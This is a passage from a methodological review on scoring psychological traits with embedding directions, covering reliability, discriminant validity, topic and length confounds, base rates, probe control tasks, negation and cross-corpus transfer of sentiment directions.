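Single words were slightly better anchors for scoring words that participants chose from a list, but questionnaire items were much better for scoring paragraphs. This may be because anchors work best when they resemble the texts being scored. Researchers who score chatbot replies should therefore be wary of a direction built from adjectives.

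Reliability explains part of the difference. When paragraphs were embedded whole, the depression direction built from words had a split-half reliability of only 0.21, so even a perfect relationship with depression could produce a correlation of at most about 0.46. The CES-D direction had a reliability of 0.55 on the same paragraphs. Scoring each sentence and averaging the results raised the two reliabilities to 0.49 and 0.74.

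The correlations in the table are higher than the raw ones because Luongo and colleagues divided each raw correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. This correction estimates what the correlation would be if the questionnaire contained no random error. For some of the depression scores from participants' own words, the raw correlations were 0.61 to 0.66, while the corrected values for that format ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The corrected figures are useful for studying a construct, but anyone predicting a person's actual questionnaire score should use the raw ones.

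The highest correlation, 0.87, is between the word direction and the CES-D. When CES-D items define the direction, testing it on CES-D scores is partly circular, because the same wording is used in both the direction and the test. This circularity seems to matter little here, since the CES-D direction correlated almost as well with the PHQ-9 (0.76) as with the CES-D (0.79) for sentence averages. A more important limitation is that participants were answering a direct question about their mood. Recovering a self-report from its wording is easier than detecting depression in a letter about something else.

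Luongo and colleagues also found that the scores had distributions similar to those of the questionnaires after they converted both to z-scores. This adds little evidence of validity, because shuffling the questionnaire scores among the participants would give a perfectly matching distribution but a correlation of about zero with the original scores.

Deng and Li (2026), in *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text*, used human coders for their convergent test. They studied posts by 177,829 users of Keep, a Chinese fitness app, in about 2.7 million weekly observations. They trained word vectors on fitness writing, averaged the vectors of the words in each user's weekly posts, and projected the average onto seven directions. Three experts reviewed the anchor words. For goal specificity, for example, these included "kg", "pace" and "heart rate" at one end and "get stronger"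 and "look better" at the other.

The scores had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.90 for goal specificity in 518 posts and 0.85 for physical and emotional state in 536 posts. Counting the anchor words gave correlations of only 0.73 and 0.16, partly because most posts contained none of them. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, for two reasons. The same three experts reviewed the anchors and rated the posts, so both may reflect their shared understanding of the constructs. The test posts also all contained relevant content, but the method was then used to score everything that users wrote. The other five directions were not compared directly with human ratings.

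Deng and Li tested their text scores against the time each user spent exercising in the following week. An increase of one standard deviation in goal commitment was associated with about 7 per cent more exercise, or roughly 1.1 minutes on an average of 15.6. More talk of difficulty was associated with about 5 per cent less. Both associations had the expected sign and were statistically significant, but significance is easy to reach with over two million observations. The regression explained 33.6 per cent of the variation within users over time, with or without the text scores.

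### Telling one trait from another

These studies are weakest on discriminant validity. Luongo and colleagues report correlations between depression directions and depression questionnaires, and between worry directions and questionnaires on anxiety and worry. Correlating each direction with the other trait's questionnaires would show whether the depression score tracks depression more closely than worry. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that both directions measure general distress.

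The comparison with VADER, which scores positive and negative words by fixed rules, gives some reason for concern. VADER's general sentiment score did about as well as the trait directions on chosen words, written words, and phrases. The directions were ahead by 0.22 to 0.28 on paragraphs. However, that comparison used the best of several directions and the best of three ways of scoring a paragraph, while VADER scored only the whole text. Applying VADER sentence by sentence would show how much of the lead comes from the directions themselves.

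Four of the directions represent sources of self-efficacy (a person's belief in their ability to succeed), such as past achievements and encouragement from others. In the Keep data, scores on these four correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.96. Goal commitment comes from a different theory, yet its scores correlated at 0.84 with those for physical and emotional state, one of the four sources. Scores this similar provide little evidence that the seven directions measure separate constructs.

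Part of the overlap between scores may come from the scoring formula. Words without a vector count as zero but still enter the average, so a post with half its words unknown has all its scores halved. This makes two usually positive scores rise and fall together whatever the post is about, and would push a usually positive score and a usually negative one in opposite directions. This matches the signs in the data, since the goal-difficulty score is negative on average and correlates at about −0.5 to −0.7 with goal commitment and the self-efficacy scores. Averaging over known words only would show how much of the correlation remains without this effect.

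Overlapping scores also make regression results hard to interpret. The score for encouragement from others had a coefficient of +0.003 for later exercise when it was the only text score in the model, but −0.231 when the scores for the other three sources of self-efficacy were added. Deng and Li had predicted a negative sign, and suggest that users who ask for encouragement may be struggling. But the other variables in the model account for about 90 per cent of the variation in the encouragement score. The negative coefficient is based only on the remaining tenth, which may no longer represent encouragement.

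Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, compared constructs from separate studies by learning a direction for each in the same set of word vectors. Plisiecki first used ratings of 13,915 English words to learn three reference directions: valence (pleasantness), arousal (activation) and dominance (a sense of control). Plisiecki then learned directions for 27 emotions from 58,009 labelled Reddit comments and projected them onto the reference directions. Joy and love fell at the pleasant end, and fear and anger at the unpleasant, activated end.

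Across the 27 emotions, however, valence and dominance correlated at 0.96, so only about 8 per cent of the variation in dominance was independent of valence. After adjusting for valence, anger still scored slightly higher on dominance than fear, as theory predicts. Plisiecki regards the overlap as expected, because people tend to see control as pleasant. Even so, a high dominance score that has not been adjusted for valence mostly reflects the pleasantness of the emotion.

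Plisiecki also learned Big Five directions from questionnaire items, using each item's correlation with the overall trait score among 307,313 people, but each direction came from only 60 short items. The fit for agreeableness was not statistically significant. For conscientiousness, fitted and actual values had a correlation of 0.72, but the adjusted R², which accounts for the number of fitted components, was only 0.27.

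Listing the words nearest to each end of a direction is a quick way to check what it contains. The low end of openness was close to political and legislative vocabulary, and the low end of extraversion was close to adverbs such as "efficiently" and "smoothly". Neither list describes a personality, so a text's score on these directions could depend on whether it discusses legislation or gives instructions.

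### How many personality traits can a model separate?

Many traits really do go together, and *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* takes this into account. It correlates 385 trait directions from a chat model's activations with one another, then compares the results with correlations from millions of human ratings of fictional characters. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.77 over 73,920 pairs of traits, and at 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. The model's directions therefore overlap much as human impressions do.

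This is good evidence that the directions reflect the meanings of the trait names, but it does not mean that they provide 385 separate measurements. Two principal components accounted for 59 per cent of the variance among the directions. One corresponded to intellectual competence, with scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant, and the other to social warmth, with scales such as friendly–unfriendly. A score for "forgiving" will therefore partly reflect general warmth.

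The profiles computed from characters' quotations had a median correlation with human ratings of 0.33 over all 385 traits, and 0.40 over the 195 traits on which the model and humans agreed best. They also beat every random shuffle of the trait labels, but a method that measured only warmth and competence would do so too, because it would place most traits roughly correctly. Removing those two components from both the computed and human profiles before comparing them would better test the individual traits.

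Cho and Cheong (2026), in *Personality Latents*, started from people's writing instead of trait names. They trained a vector of 128 numbers for each person to help a language model predict that person's posts. They used no personality labels in training, then compared the vectors with the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into one of two types on each of four axes, such as introvert or extravert.

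The linear directions for the four MBTI axes reportedly had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.74, were nearly perpendicular to one another, and matched none of the leading principal components. The vectors contain some information about type, but the MBTI axes are not the main ways in which people's writing varies. A researcher who named the first principal component of such vectors "introversion" would probably be wrong.

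Perpendicular directions are weaker evidence of separate traits than they seem, for two reasons. The correlation between scores on two directions v₁ and v₂ depends on the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors being scored:

corr = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

Scores on perpendicular directions can still be correlated. If two coordinates correlate at 0.8, for example, so do scores on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Estimation error also makes estimated directions look closer to perpendicular. If two true directions have a cosine of 0.8, and each estimate has a cosine of 0.5 with its true direction and independent errors, the estimates have a cosine of only about 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Both problems could also affect the nearly perpendicular Big Five directions of Frising and Balcells. Correlations between the scores of new texts would be more informative than angles.

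The results also depended heavily on the choice of criterion. Cho and Cheong gave a language model the vectors of people outside the training set and scored the personality of its answers. The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.78 for MBTI types that people had declared on a forum, but only 0.56 to 0.59 for Big Five traits from a questionnaire. People who declare their type on a forum may also write in ways that fit it, so success with one kind of label does not carry over to another.

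Supervised training on long texts does not remove the difficulty. *FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) used life-story interviews and Big Five scores from 1,332 people. Its model combines a language model's averaged activations with counts of psychologically relevant words, and learns a separate representation for each of the six facets, or narrower traits, within each Big Five trait. The highest AUROC for classifying people as above or below the median on a facet was 0.74. For the broad traits, R² ranged from 0.328 for openness to 0.008 for neuroticism.

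Training on facet labels encourages a model to separate related traits, while taking a difference in means does not. Yet Arumugam and colleagues' trained prediction for neuroticism was almost useless, so a neuroticism score from an untrained direction deserves particular suspicion. A facet's AUROC also measures only how well its prediction matches its own label. Discriminant validity would require each prediction to match its own facet better than it matches neighbouring ones.

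### Group averages and individual documents

A score can be accurate enough to compare groups but too noisy to judge one document. Suppose the score and the trait, both expressed as z-scores, correlate at r = 0.6. The best estimate of the trait in a text with score z is then rz, with a typical error of √(1 − r²) = 0.8. A text that scores one standard deviation above average has an estimated trait level of 0.6, but the 95 per cent range runs from about −1.0 to 2.2, so the text could easily have less of the trait than average.

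If errors are independent, averaging 400 texts reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.8/√400 = 0.04. An investigator could therefore detect a small difference between two large collections even though the individual scores are poor. Averaging does not reduce errors that the texts share. If holiday letters score 0.3 too high for cheerfulness because of their subject, the average of 400 such letters is also 0.3 too high. Plisiecki warns against using such directions to draw conclusions about individuals, and limits their use to finding regularities in large datasets.

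Decisions about single documents are hardest when a trait is rare, as in the earlier example of setting a threshold. In round numbers, a classifier that detects 90 per cent of flattering documents and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others will, among 10,000 documents of which 1 per cent are flattering, flag 90 flattering documents and 990 others. Only 90 of the 1,080 flags, or about 8 per cent, are correct. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

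P(trait | flag) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

A classifier with an AUROC of 0.74, like the best facet in *FACET*, would do worse. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would detect about 35 per cent of flattering documents, and only about 3.5 per cent of flags would be correct.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common the trait is. With the original classifier, 50 per cent of flags would be correct if one document in ten were flattering, and 90 per cent if half were. Contrastive pairs are half trait texts by design, so a test on held-out pairs would suggest that 90 per cent of flags are correct. If only 1 per cent of documents were flattering, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 per cent, with no drop in the detection rate, for half the flags to be correct.

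### Ranking and filtering

People who use trait scores only to rank or filter texts can reply that most of this does not apply to them. A ranking needs no unit or zero point, and it can be useful even if the trait is slightly mislabelled. In the example above, the 1,080 flagged documents include 90 flattering ones, whereas 1,080 documents chosen at random would include about 11. Reading only the flagged documents reduces the reading by almost nine tenths, and a person makes the final decision. Similarly, Chen and colleagues could justify selecting training data with persona vectors by its effect on the fine-tuned model, without showing that each score measured the trait in the text.

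This reply is reasonable, but ranking still requires validation for the particular use. Someone has to label a sample of the top-ranked texts from the real collection and check that the ranking beats simple alternatives such as length or a sentiment score, because otherwise the trait direction adds nothing.

Checking what the filter misses takes more work. The 8,920 unflagged documents in the example contain 10 flattering ones, so a random sample of 300 would probably include none. Finding none in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent, or 89 missed documents, so the filter could be catching anywhere from half to nearly all of the flattering documents. Showing that a collection is free of a trait therefore takes a much larger sample than showing that the top of a ranking is worth reading.

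Discriminant validity matters most when a filter deletes texts without anyone reading them. In the example, the filter would remove 990 acceptable documents along with the 90 flattering ones. If the score also rises with enthusiasm, those 990 would be more enthusiastic than the documents that remain, and a model trained on the remainder could become colder as well as less flattering. A developer who then reports that flattery in the data has fallen by 90 per cent is again using the score as a measurement, and would need independent ratings to support the figure.

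## Does the direction carry the trait or the topic?

A difference in means includes every average difference between two groups of texts, including those the investigator did not mean to measure. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the three coordinates represent the trait, cooking and travel. The trait texts are about cooking and have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), while the non-trait texts are about travel and have the embedding (0, 0, 1). The difference is (0.6, 0.8, −1), which has length √2, so the unit direction is about (0.424, 0.566, −0.707). The table compares its scores with those of the direction from matched pairs.

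| Text | Embedding | Score, topics confounded | Score, topics matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait, cooking | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.707 | 0.454 |
| Neutral, cooking | (0, 1, 0) | 0.566 | −0.162 |
| Trait, travel | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.311 | 0.454 |
| Neutral, travel | (0, 0, 1) | −0.707 | −0.162 |

With the threshold at the midpoint, 0, the confounded direction classifies a neutral recipe as showing the trait and a trait text about travel as not showing it. Testing on held-out texts collected in the same way would not reveal this problem, because the trait texts would again all be about cooking and the neutral texts all about travel. The AUROC would be 1.

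### How matched pairs cancel the topic

Suppose the trait adds the same vector a to any text, and let mₜ be the average embedding of neutral texts on topic t. If topic t makes up a share pₜ of the trait texts and qₜ of the others, then

μ₊ − μ₋ = a + Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ) mₜ

Pairing texts within topics makes pₜ equal to qₜ for every topic, so the sum is zero and only a remains. (Normalisation leaves the small negative topic entries seen in the worked example.)

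A moderate topic imbalance can badly distort the learned direction. Suppose two topics have average embeddings 1 apart, and one of them makes up 60 per cent of the texts with the trait and 40 per cent of the texts without it. The topic term then has length 0.2, the same as the trait's shift in the running example. If the two are at right angles, the learned direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true one. That is no better than learning from 15 matched pairs, and collecting more texts with the same imbalance doesn't help.

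LDA can correct a partial imbalance, because topic then varies within each group. In this example, the variance along the topic axis is at least 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the variance along the trait axis is 0.01, LDA gives the trait axis about 24 times as much weight. LDA can't correct the cooking and travel example, because topic doesn't vary within either group.

### Length, register and the style of a generating model

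Matching pairs by topic removes only what the two texts share. If a flattering reply is a plain reply with a paragraph of praise added, the direction also captures the difference between long and short texts. It also captures differences in register, such as formal versus chatty wording.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. With BGE, an embedder trained on similarity, the average cosine between comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. With mpnet, another such embedder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, so the risk from text length depends on the embedder.

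They also used a placebo test, replacing every comment with a random one of similar length. In DeBERTa, an encoder without similarity training, the placebo reproduced 81 per cent of an apparent difference between conservative and liberal commenters. An investigator could test a trait direction similarly by replacing each training text with a random one of the same length and relearning the direction. If the placebo direction separates held-out texts almost as well as the original, length may explain much of the result.

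*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that pooling texts whose meaning shifts from sentence to sentence may cause the effects that others attribute to length. Whichever is the cause, trait texts that are longer or more varied would distort a trait direction. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no strong correlation between any single entry of an embedding and relative text length. But the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2 across 368 entries, and a direction that combines many weakly correlated entries can still correlate strongly with length.

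A trait direction can also reflect whether a person or a language model wrote the training texts. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared human-written passages with language-model rewrites meant to preserve their meaning. The average shift from human to machine text had a similar direction across 14 datasets. Huang and colleagues learned this direction from passages by Llama 2 and removed it from the embeddings of five retrieval models, which reduced the models' preference for machine-written text. Removing it also reduced their preference for text by a different model, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 tests. If a language model writes the trait texts and people write the others, the trait direction will probably include this shift.

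Using a different language model for each group would not solve the problem, because embedders can learn to tell the models' writing apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned embedders to identify which model wrote a text, and they did so with very high accuracy. It is safer to have the same model, or the same people, write both texts in each pair.

### Removing a known confounder

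When matched pairs are unavailable, an investigator can try to remove a labelled confounder from the embeddings before learning the direction. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) make the smallest linear change to the embeddings that leaves them uncorrelated with the label. The dot product of the changed embeddings with any direction is then also uncorrelated with the label on the texts used to fit the change. In one multilingual search test, the counterpart ranked first for 18% of documents before they removed language and 83% after.

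This method doesn't work on the cooking and travel example because the topic and trait labels are identical there. Removing the topic makes the two group averages equal, which leaves no difference to learn a direction from. When the topic and trait are less strongly associated, removing the topic still removes part of the trait. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can alter related content and leaves unlabelled confounders in place.

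In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) tried to remove information about language or source from embeddings without using labels, for example by clustering the embeddings and treating each cluster as a label. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, this worked as well as using the true labels. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers, it left more information about the source than using the true labels did (an AUROC of 0.699 against 0.615). In some cases a non-linear classifier could still identify the confounder when a linear one could not. This matters less for a trait score, which is a dot product and therefore linear.

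### A clinical test on three axes

*CG-Probes* tests matched pairs on text embeddings. The aim is to detect risky queries before an AI assistant for cancer patients answers them. The researchers worked with oncologists to define three axes, each graded from 0 to 2.

- Medical urgency grades physical symptoms by how soon they need attention. A cough gets 0, and a swollen face with difficulty breathing gets 2.
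- Psychological urgency runs from no expressed distress to suicidal intent. The grade depends on the thought and not the tone, so a calm statement of suicidal intent still gets 2.
- Topic sensitivity grades the subject itself. Asking where to go for screening gets 0, and asking how to tell one's children about a diagnosis gets 2.

The researchers collected 79,658 Czech search queries from a cancer centre's website and grouped them into topic clusters. They assigned each cluster entirely to the training, validation or test set, so that a direction could not do well by detecting a particular cluster from training. A direction could still do well by detecting broader differences in subject that run through many clusters, such as the difference between medical and administrative queries.

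The logs contained only 28 queries with the highest grade of medical urgency and 2 with the highest grade of psychological urgency. The researchers kept all of these for evaluation, so they had Gemini 3.5 Flash create high-grade training queries by rewriting real ones while preserving their topic, length and register. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the rewrites without access to the intended grade, and confirmed 94 per cent of them for medical urgency and 90 per cent for psychological urgency.

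Topic sensitivity had no such pairs, because making a subject more or less sensitive usually means changing the subject. All the training queries for this axis were real.

To estimate each direction, the researchers took each high-grade query and subtracted its low-grade partner. If it had no partner, they subtracted the average grade-0 query in the same cluster or, if the cluster had none, the average of all grade-0 queries. They then compared the resulting grades with those of two oncologists on 90 real queries (89 for topic sensitivity), measuring agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa.

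| | Medical urgency | Psychological urgency | Topic sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade training queries with a matched partner | 79% | 54% | 0% |
| Agreement of the direction with the oncologists | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between the oncologists | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Share of score variance explained by topic | 12% | 22% | 81% |
| Effect of changing the grade, relative to a paraphrase | 3.7 times | 6.2 times | 1.9 times |

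(The oncologists' figure for topic sensitivity is from after they had settled on a common rule for a type of query that caused 100 of their 101 disagreements.)

On the two urgency axes, the directions performed about as well as two open-weight language models, which scored 0.64 and 0.72 for medical urgency and 0.76 and 0.89 for psychological urgency. GPT-5.4 scored 0.73 for medical urgency and 0.98 for psychological urgency. The directions handled queries about 30 times as fast as the smaller open-weight model.

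### Why topic sensitivity failed

For 82 per cent of the high-grade queries on topic sensitivity, the researchers subtracted the average of all grade-0 queries, which were mostly administrative. The direction therefore separated medical from administrative queries, much as the confounded direction separated cooking from travel. It could score a question about treatment as more sensitive than one about parking, but gave little basis for separating an ordinary medical question from one about dying.

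The 81 per cent figure exaggerates the failure. Even perfect scores for topic sensitivity would vary with topic, because that axis measures a property of the topic itself. Small clusters also produce some variation by chance. If the percentages cover all the graded queries, topic would appear to explain about 15 per cent of the variation in random scores on the urgency axes and 35 per cent on topic sensitivity. The actual figures for the urgency axes would then be little higher than chance.

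The low agreement with the oncologists is stronger evidence of failure, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.84 on this axis. A linear classifier trained with equal weight on each grade reached 0.58, and a small neural network did no better. The researchers blame the way they built the pairs and do not conclude that there is no direction for topic sensitivity. A fairer test would compare high-grade queries with ordinary medical ones instead of administrative ones.

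### What the checks can detect

The study's most informative check is a counterfactual test that changed a query's grade while keeping its topic, and compared the change in score with the change from a paraphrase that kept both. On the urgency axes, changing the grade moved the score several times as far as paraphrasing did, and moved it the expected way for 94 to 99 per cent of queries. For topic sensitivity, the share was 78 per cent. A direction that followed only the topic would respond no more to a change of grade than to a paraphrase. But an edit that raises the grade may also add emotional language, so this test can't establish that the direction responds only to urgency.

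In another check, the researchers shuffled the grades across queries and relearned each direction. Performance fell to chance on all three axes, including topic sensitivity, so the check did not detect the topic confound. The shuffled-label control that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for steering has the same weakness, because shuffling removes a confounder along with the trait.

The cosine between the psychological and medical urgency directions was 0.40 to 0.60, depending on the embedder and the instruction, so moving one unit along the psychological direction raises the medical urgency score by about half a unit. Some overlap is plausible because a desperate message may describe both physical and emotional suffering. But both directions also came largely from comparing Gemini's rewrites with real queries, and any style common to those rewrites would add to the overlap. The topic sensitivity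 direction, which used only real queries, had cosines of 0.13 to 0.50 with the other two.

The researchers tried to limit this problem by having a model from another family write the synthetic test queries. This helps with habits peculiar to Gemini, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that different language models differ from human writing in some of the same ways. The results on real queries are more reassuring. People wrote all 90, so a direction could not score better on them by detecting machine-written text, and agreement on medical urgency was about the same on real queries (0.65) as on synthetic ones (0.63).

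### Instructions to the embedder

Three of the four embedders accept an instruction, and its effect depended on the axis. The most consistent result was for medical urgency, where describing the axis in the instruction raised agreement for all three embedders, from 0.21–0.34 with no instruction to 0.61–0.65. The fourth, text-embedding-3-large, takes no instruction and scored 0.25.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a generic instruction scored highest on psychological urgency (0.81), but the same type of instruction reduced Harrier-27B's score from 0.62 to 0.09. On topic sensitivity, gemini-embedding-2 scored 0.49 with a generic instruction and 0.26 when the instruction described the axis. The researchers suggest that instructions suppress the topic information on which this direction depends.

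### Limits of the clinical study

The researchers used the same 90 queries to choose the best of 13 combinations of embedder and instruction and to report the results, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high. This matters little for medical urgency, where all six combinations with an instruction specific to the axis scored between 0.60 and 0.65. For psychological urgency, the best score was 0.81 and the second-best was only 0.67, so luck may have contributed more to the best score.

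The small sample also limits the comparison with language models. The differences from the two open-weight models were not statistically significant, but the study could establish equivalence only to within 0.18.

Real high-risk queries were especially scarce. In the wider evaluation pool of 400 queries, about 65 per cent of those with the highest medical urgency and 97 per cent of those with the highest psychological urgency were synthetic. At most two of the 90 real queries express suicidal intent. The agreement of 0.81 therefore mainly reflects the difference between distress and no distress, and is weak evidence about detecting suicidal intent in real queries.

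In a separate test on 28 real medical emergencies, labelled by GPT-5.4, the direction rated none as benign, while the smaller open-weight model missed 8. With only 28 cases, the direction's true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. The direction also flagged 19.5 per cent of 133 benign queries, while the open-weight model flagged none. All the queries came from one hospital and were in one language, and none was part of a longer conversation.

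### Control tasks and the critique of probes

The shuffled-label check comes from a wider debate about what a successful probe shows. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's accuracy reflects information in the vectors or the probe's ability to memorise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they also used a control task in which each word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising each word's label.

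A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, while a small neural network was 97.3 and 92.8 per cent accurate. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This favours simple probes such as trait directions, but a simple probe can still learn the wrong property. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for concepts in images can be highly accurate even when they rely entirely on features that merely accompany the concept.

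*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other criticisms. One is that a probe can find information that the model never uses. This matters for explaining a model but not much for scoring documents, where the score only has to follow the trait. Another is that control tasks suit properties of words, and it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. A probe can memorise a random label for "bank" in training and apply it when the word recurs in testing. Documents seldom recur, so a probe can't apply labels shuffled across documents to new texts. This explains why the topic sensitivity direction passed the shuffled-label check.

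Some researchers dispute the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects that random labels make an unnatural task, in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb. It compares probes by how much information about the property is lost when a function simplifies the vectors. Belinkov reports that later work found this criterion almost equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, so a probe that has to memorise a lot scores worse even if it is accurate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control tasks ranked its probes in the opposite order to its other tests, and questions whether success on random labels can be attributed to the probe alone. The review *Understanding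 AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a baseline.

A control for a trait direction should keep the suspected confounder and remove only the trait. If the suspected confounder is topic, an investigator can shuffle the trait labels among texts on the same topic, which leaves each topic's share of trait texts unchanged. A direction learned from the shuffled labels then shows how well topic alone can predict the trait labels.

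- In the cooking and travel example, every cooking text has the trait label, so shuffling within topics changes nothing. The control scores as well as the original direction, which exposes the confound.
- With matched pairs, half the texts on each topic have the label, so shuffling leaves only noise and the control's AUROC should be about 0.5.
- With the 60 and 40 per cent split, a control that perfectly identified the topic would reach an AUROC of 0.6. A trait direction with an AUROC of 0.65 would then be only slightly better than topic alone.

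*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for a different confounder, position in the reasoning. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they had learned more than position.

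### Texts that mention, quote or deny a trait

A text can contain the vocabulary of a trait without its writer showing that trait, as in a leaflet about depression, a review that quotes a flattering letter, or the sentence "I am not worried". Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to online moderation, where software can classify a post as hateful because it quotes a hateful claim that it goes on to reject. Matching trait and non-trait texts by topic does not prevent this error if none of the non-trait texts mention the trait.

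Most of the evidence on embeddings concerns negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, added or removed a negation in English sentences and compared the altered sentences with others that people had rated for similarity to the originals. On average across the embedders tested, a sentence was closer to its negation than to a very dissimilar sentence in 99.27 per cent of cases. Even when the other sentence was a close paraphrase, the negation was closer in almost a quarter of cases. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes such errors to learning from context, since a statement and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts.

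Embeddings can still contain information about negation despite these similarities. In one of Cao's examples, a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.94. If both embeddings have length one, they are √(2 × 0.06) ≈ 0.35 apart, which is further than the 0.2 between the trait and non-trait averages in the running example. A trait direction could detect the negation if enough of this shift lay along it. Cao also improved how embeddings handle negation by giving more weight to some of their entries, without retraining the embedders, so the embeddings already contained at least some of the information.

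A more serious problem is that "not" may shift different texts in the same direction. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that embed images and captions in one space. The shifts from different concepts to their negations had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with each other. If document embedders behave similarly, a trait direction will give some negated texts the wrong score. Suppose "happy" scores 0.3 and "sad" scores −0.3 on a happiness direction, and "not" lowers both scores by 0.1. "Not happy" then scores 0.2, which is correctly lower than "happy", but "not sad" scores −0.4 and appears sadder than "sad". The shifts in the study were only partly shared, so the part specific to each concept could still reverse the meaning correctly.

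*Know-Thy-Not* (2026), which also concerns images and captions, argues that a single text embedding can dilute a negated concept but cannot reject it. Dilution might be enough for a trait score, because a sentence that denies distress only needs to score about as low as a neutral sentence.

An investigator can reduce these errors by including mentions, quotations and denials of the trait among the non-trait texts. Suppose the first coordinate records whether a text flatters and the second whether it uses the vocabulary of flattery. Flattering texts are at (1, 1), texts with neither are at (0, 0), and texts that only mention flattery are at (0, 1).

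| Non-trait training texts | Direction | Score of a flattering text | Score of a mere mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plain | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Half plain, half mentions | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| All mentions | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Learning the direction by contrasting flattering texts with texts that only mention flattery works only if the embedder separates the two. If it doesn't, both groups will have nearly the same average embedding, and the learned direction will be mostly noise. Scoring held-out mentions, quotations and denials separately from ordinary non-flattering texts would show whether the contrast has worked.

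Quotations also complicate the advice to score long documents sentence by sentence and keep the highest score. A quoted compliment scored on its own loses the surrounding words that show the writer disagrees with it. The investigator should therefore read the highest-scoring sentences in context, or embed each one with its neighbours.

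## Does one straight line fit the trait, and does it hold on new texts?

A direction learned from well-matched texts can still fail in two ways. Degrees of the trait may not fall in order along a single line. For example, mildly flattering texts may score no higher than texts with no flattery. Or the degrees may fall in order along one line in the training texts but along a different line in other texts. Graded ratings of one collection of texts can test for the first failure, but testing for the second requires another collection.

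### Sentiment across three corpora

*Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* tests both assumptions on 19,257 texts written between 1798 and 2013, using the formula and embedder of the 2025 sentiment study. Human raters had scored all the texts for valence (pleasantness) and some of them for arousal (intensity) and dominance (a sense of control).

| Corpus | Texts | Period | Language | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
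| Fiction4 | 6,300 literary sentences | 1798–1965 | Danish, English | Valence |
| EmoBank | 10,062 mostly non-literary sentences | 1990–2008 | English | Valence, arousal, dominance |
| Facebook | 2,895 status updates | 2012–2013 | English | Valence, arousal |

The researchers called a text positive if its valence was at least one standard deviation above the corpus average, negative if it was at least one below, and neutral otherwise. They learned a direction from the positive and negative texts of each corpus and tested it on all three. The table gives the rank correlations with human ratings.

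| Tested on | Learned from Fiction4 | Learned from EmoBank | Learned from Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction4 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| EmoBank | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Facebook | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Moving to a new corpus lowered the correlation by at most 0.04. The tests within one corpus included the training texts, but separating training and test texts gave almost the same results (0.66, 0.71 and 0.70). The drop was larger in some genres. On EmoBank's essays, the Facebook direction correlated at 0.55, compared with 0.63 for the direction learned from EmoBank. On the Danish hymns and fairy tales, it correlated at 0.62 and 0.61, compared with 0.67 on both for the direction learned from Fiction4. These last two drops are small for a change of language and genre and a gap of more than a century. However, the study used only one embedder, which was multilingual, and Danish and English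 are related languages.

A direction can transfer well and still do worse than another tool. A sentiment classifier fine-tuned on Twitter posts reached 0.74 on the Facebook updates, higher than any of the directions, though every direction beat it on Fiction4. The correlations also compare texts only within the same corpus, so a threshold chosen on hymns might still be wrong for status updates.

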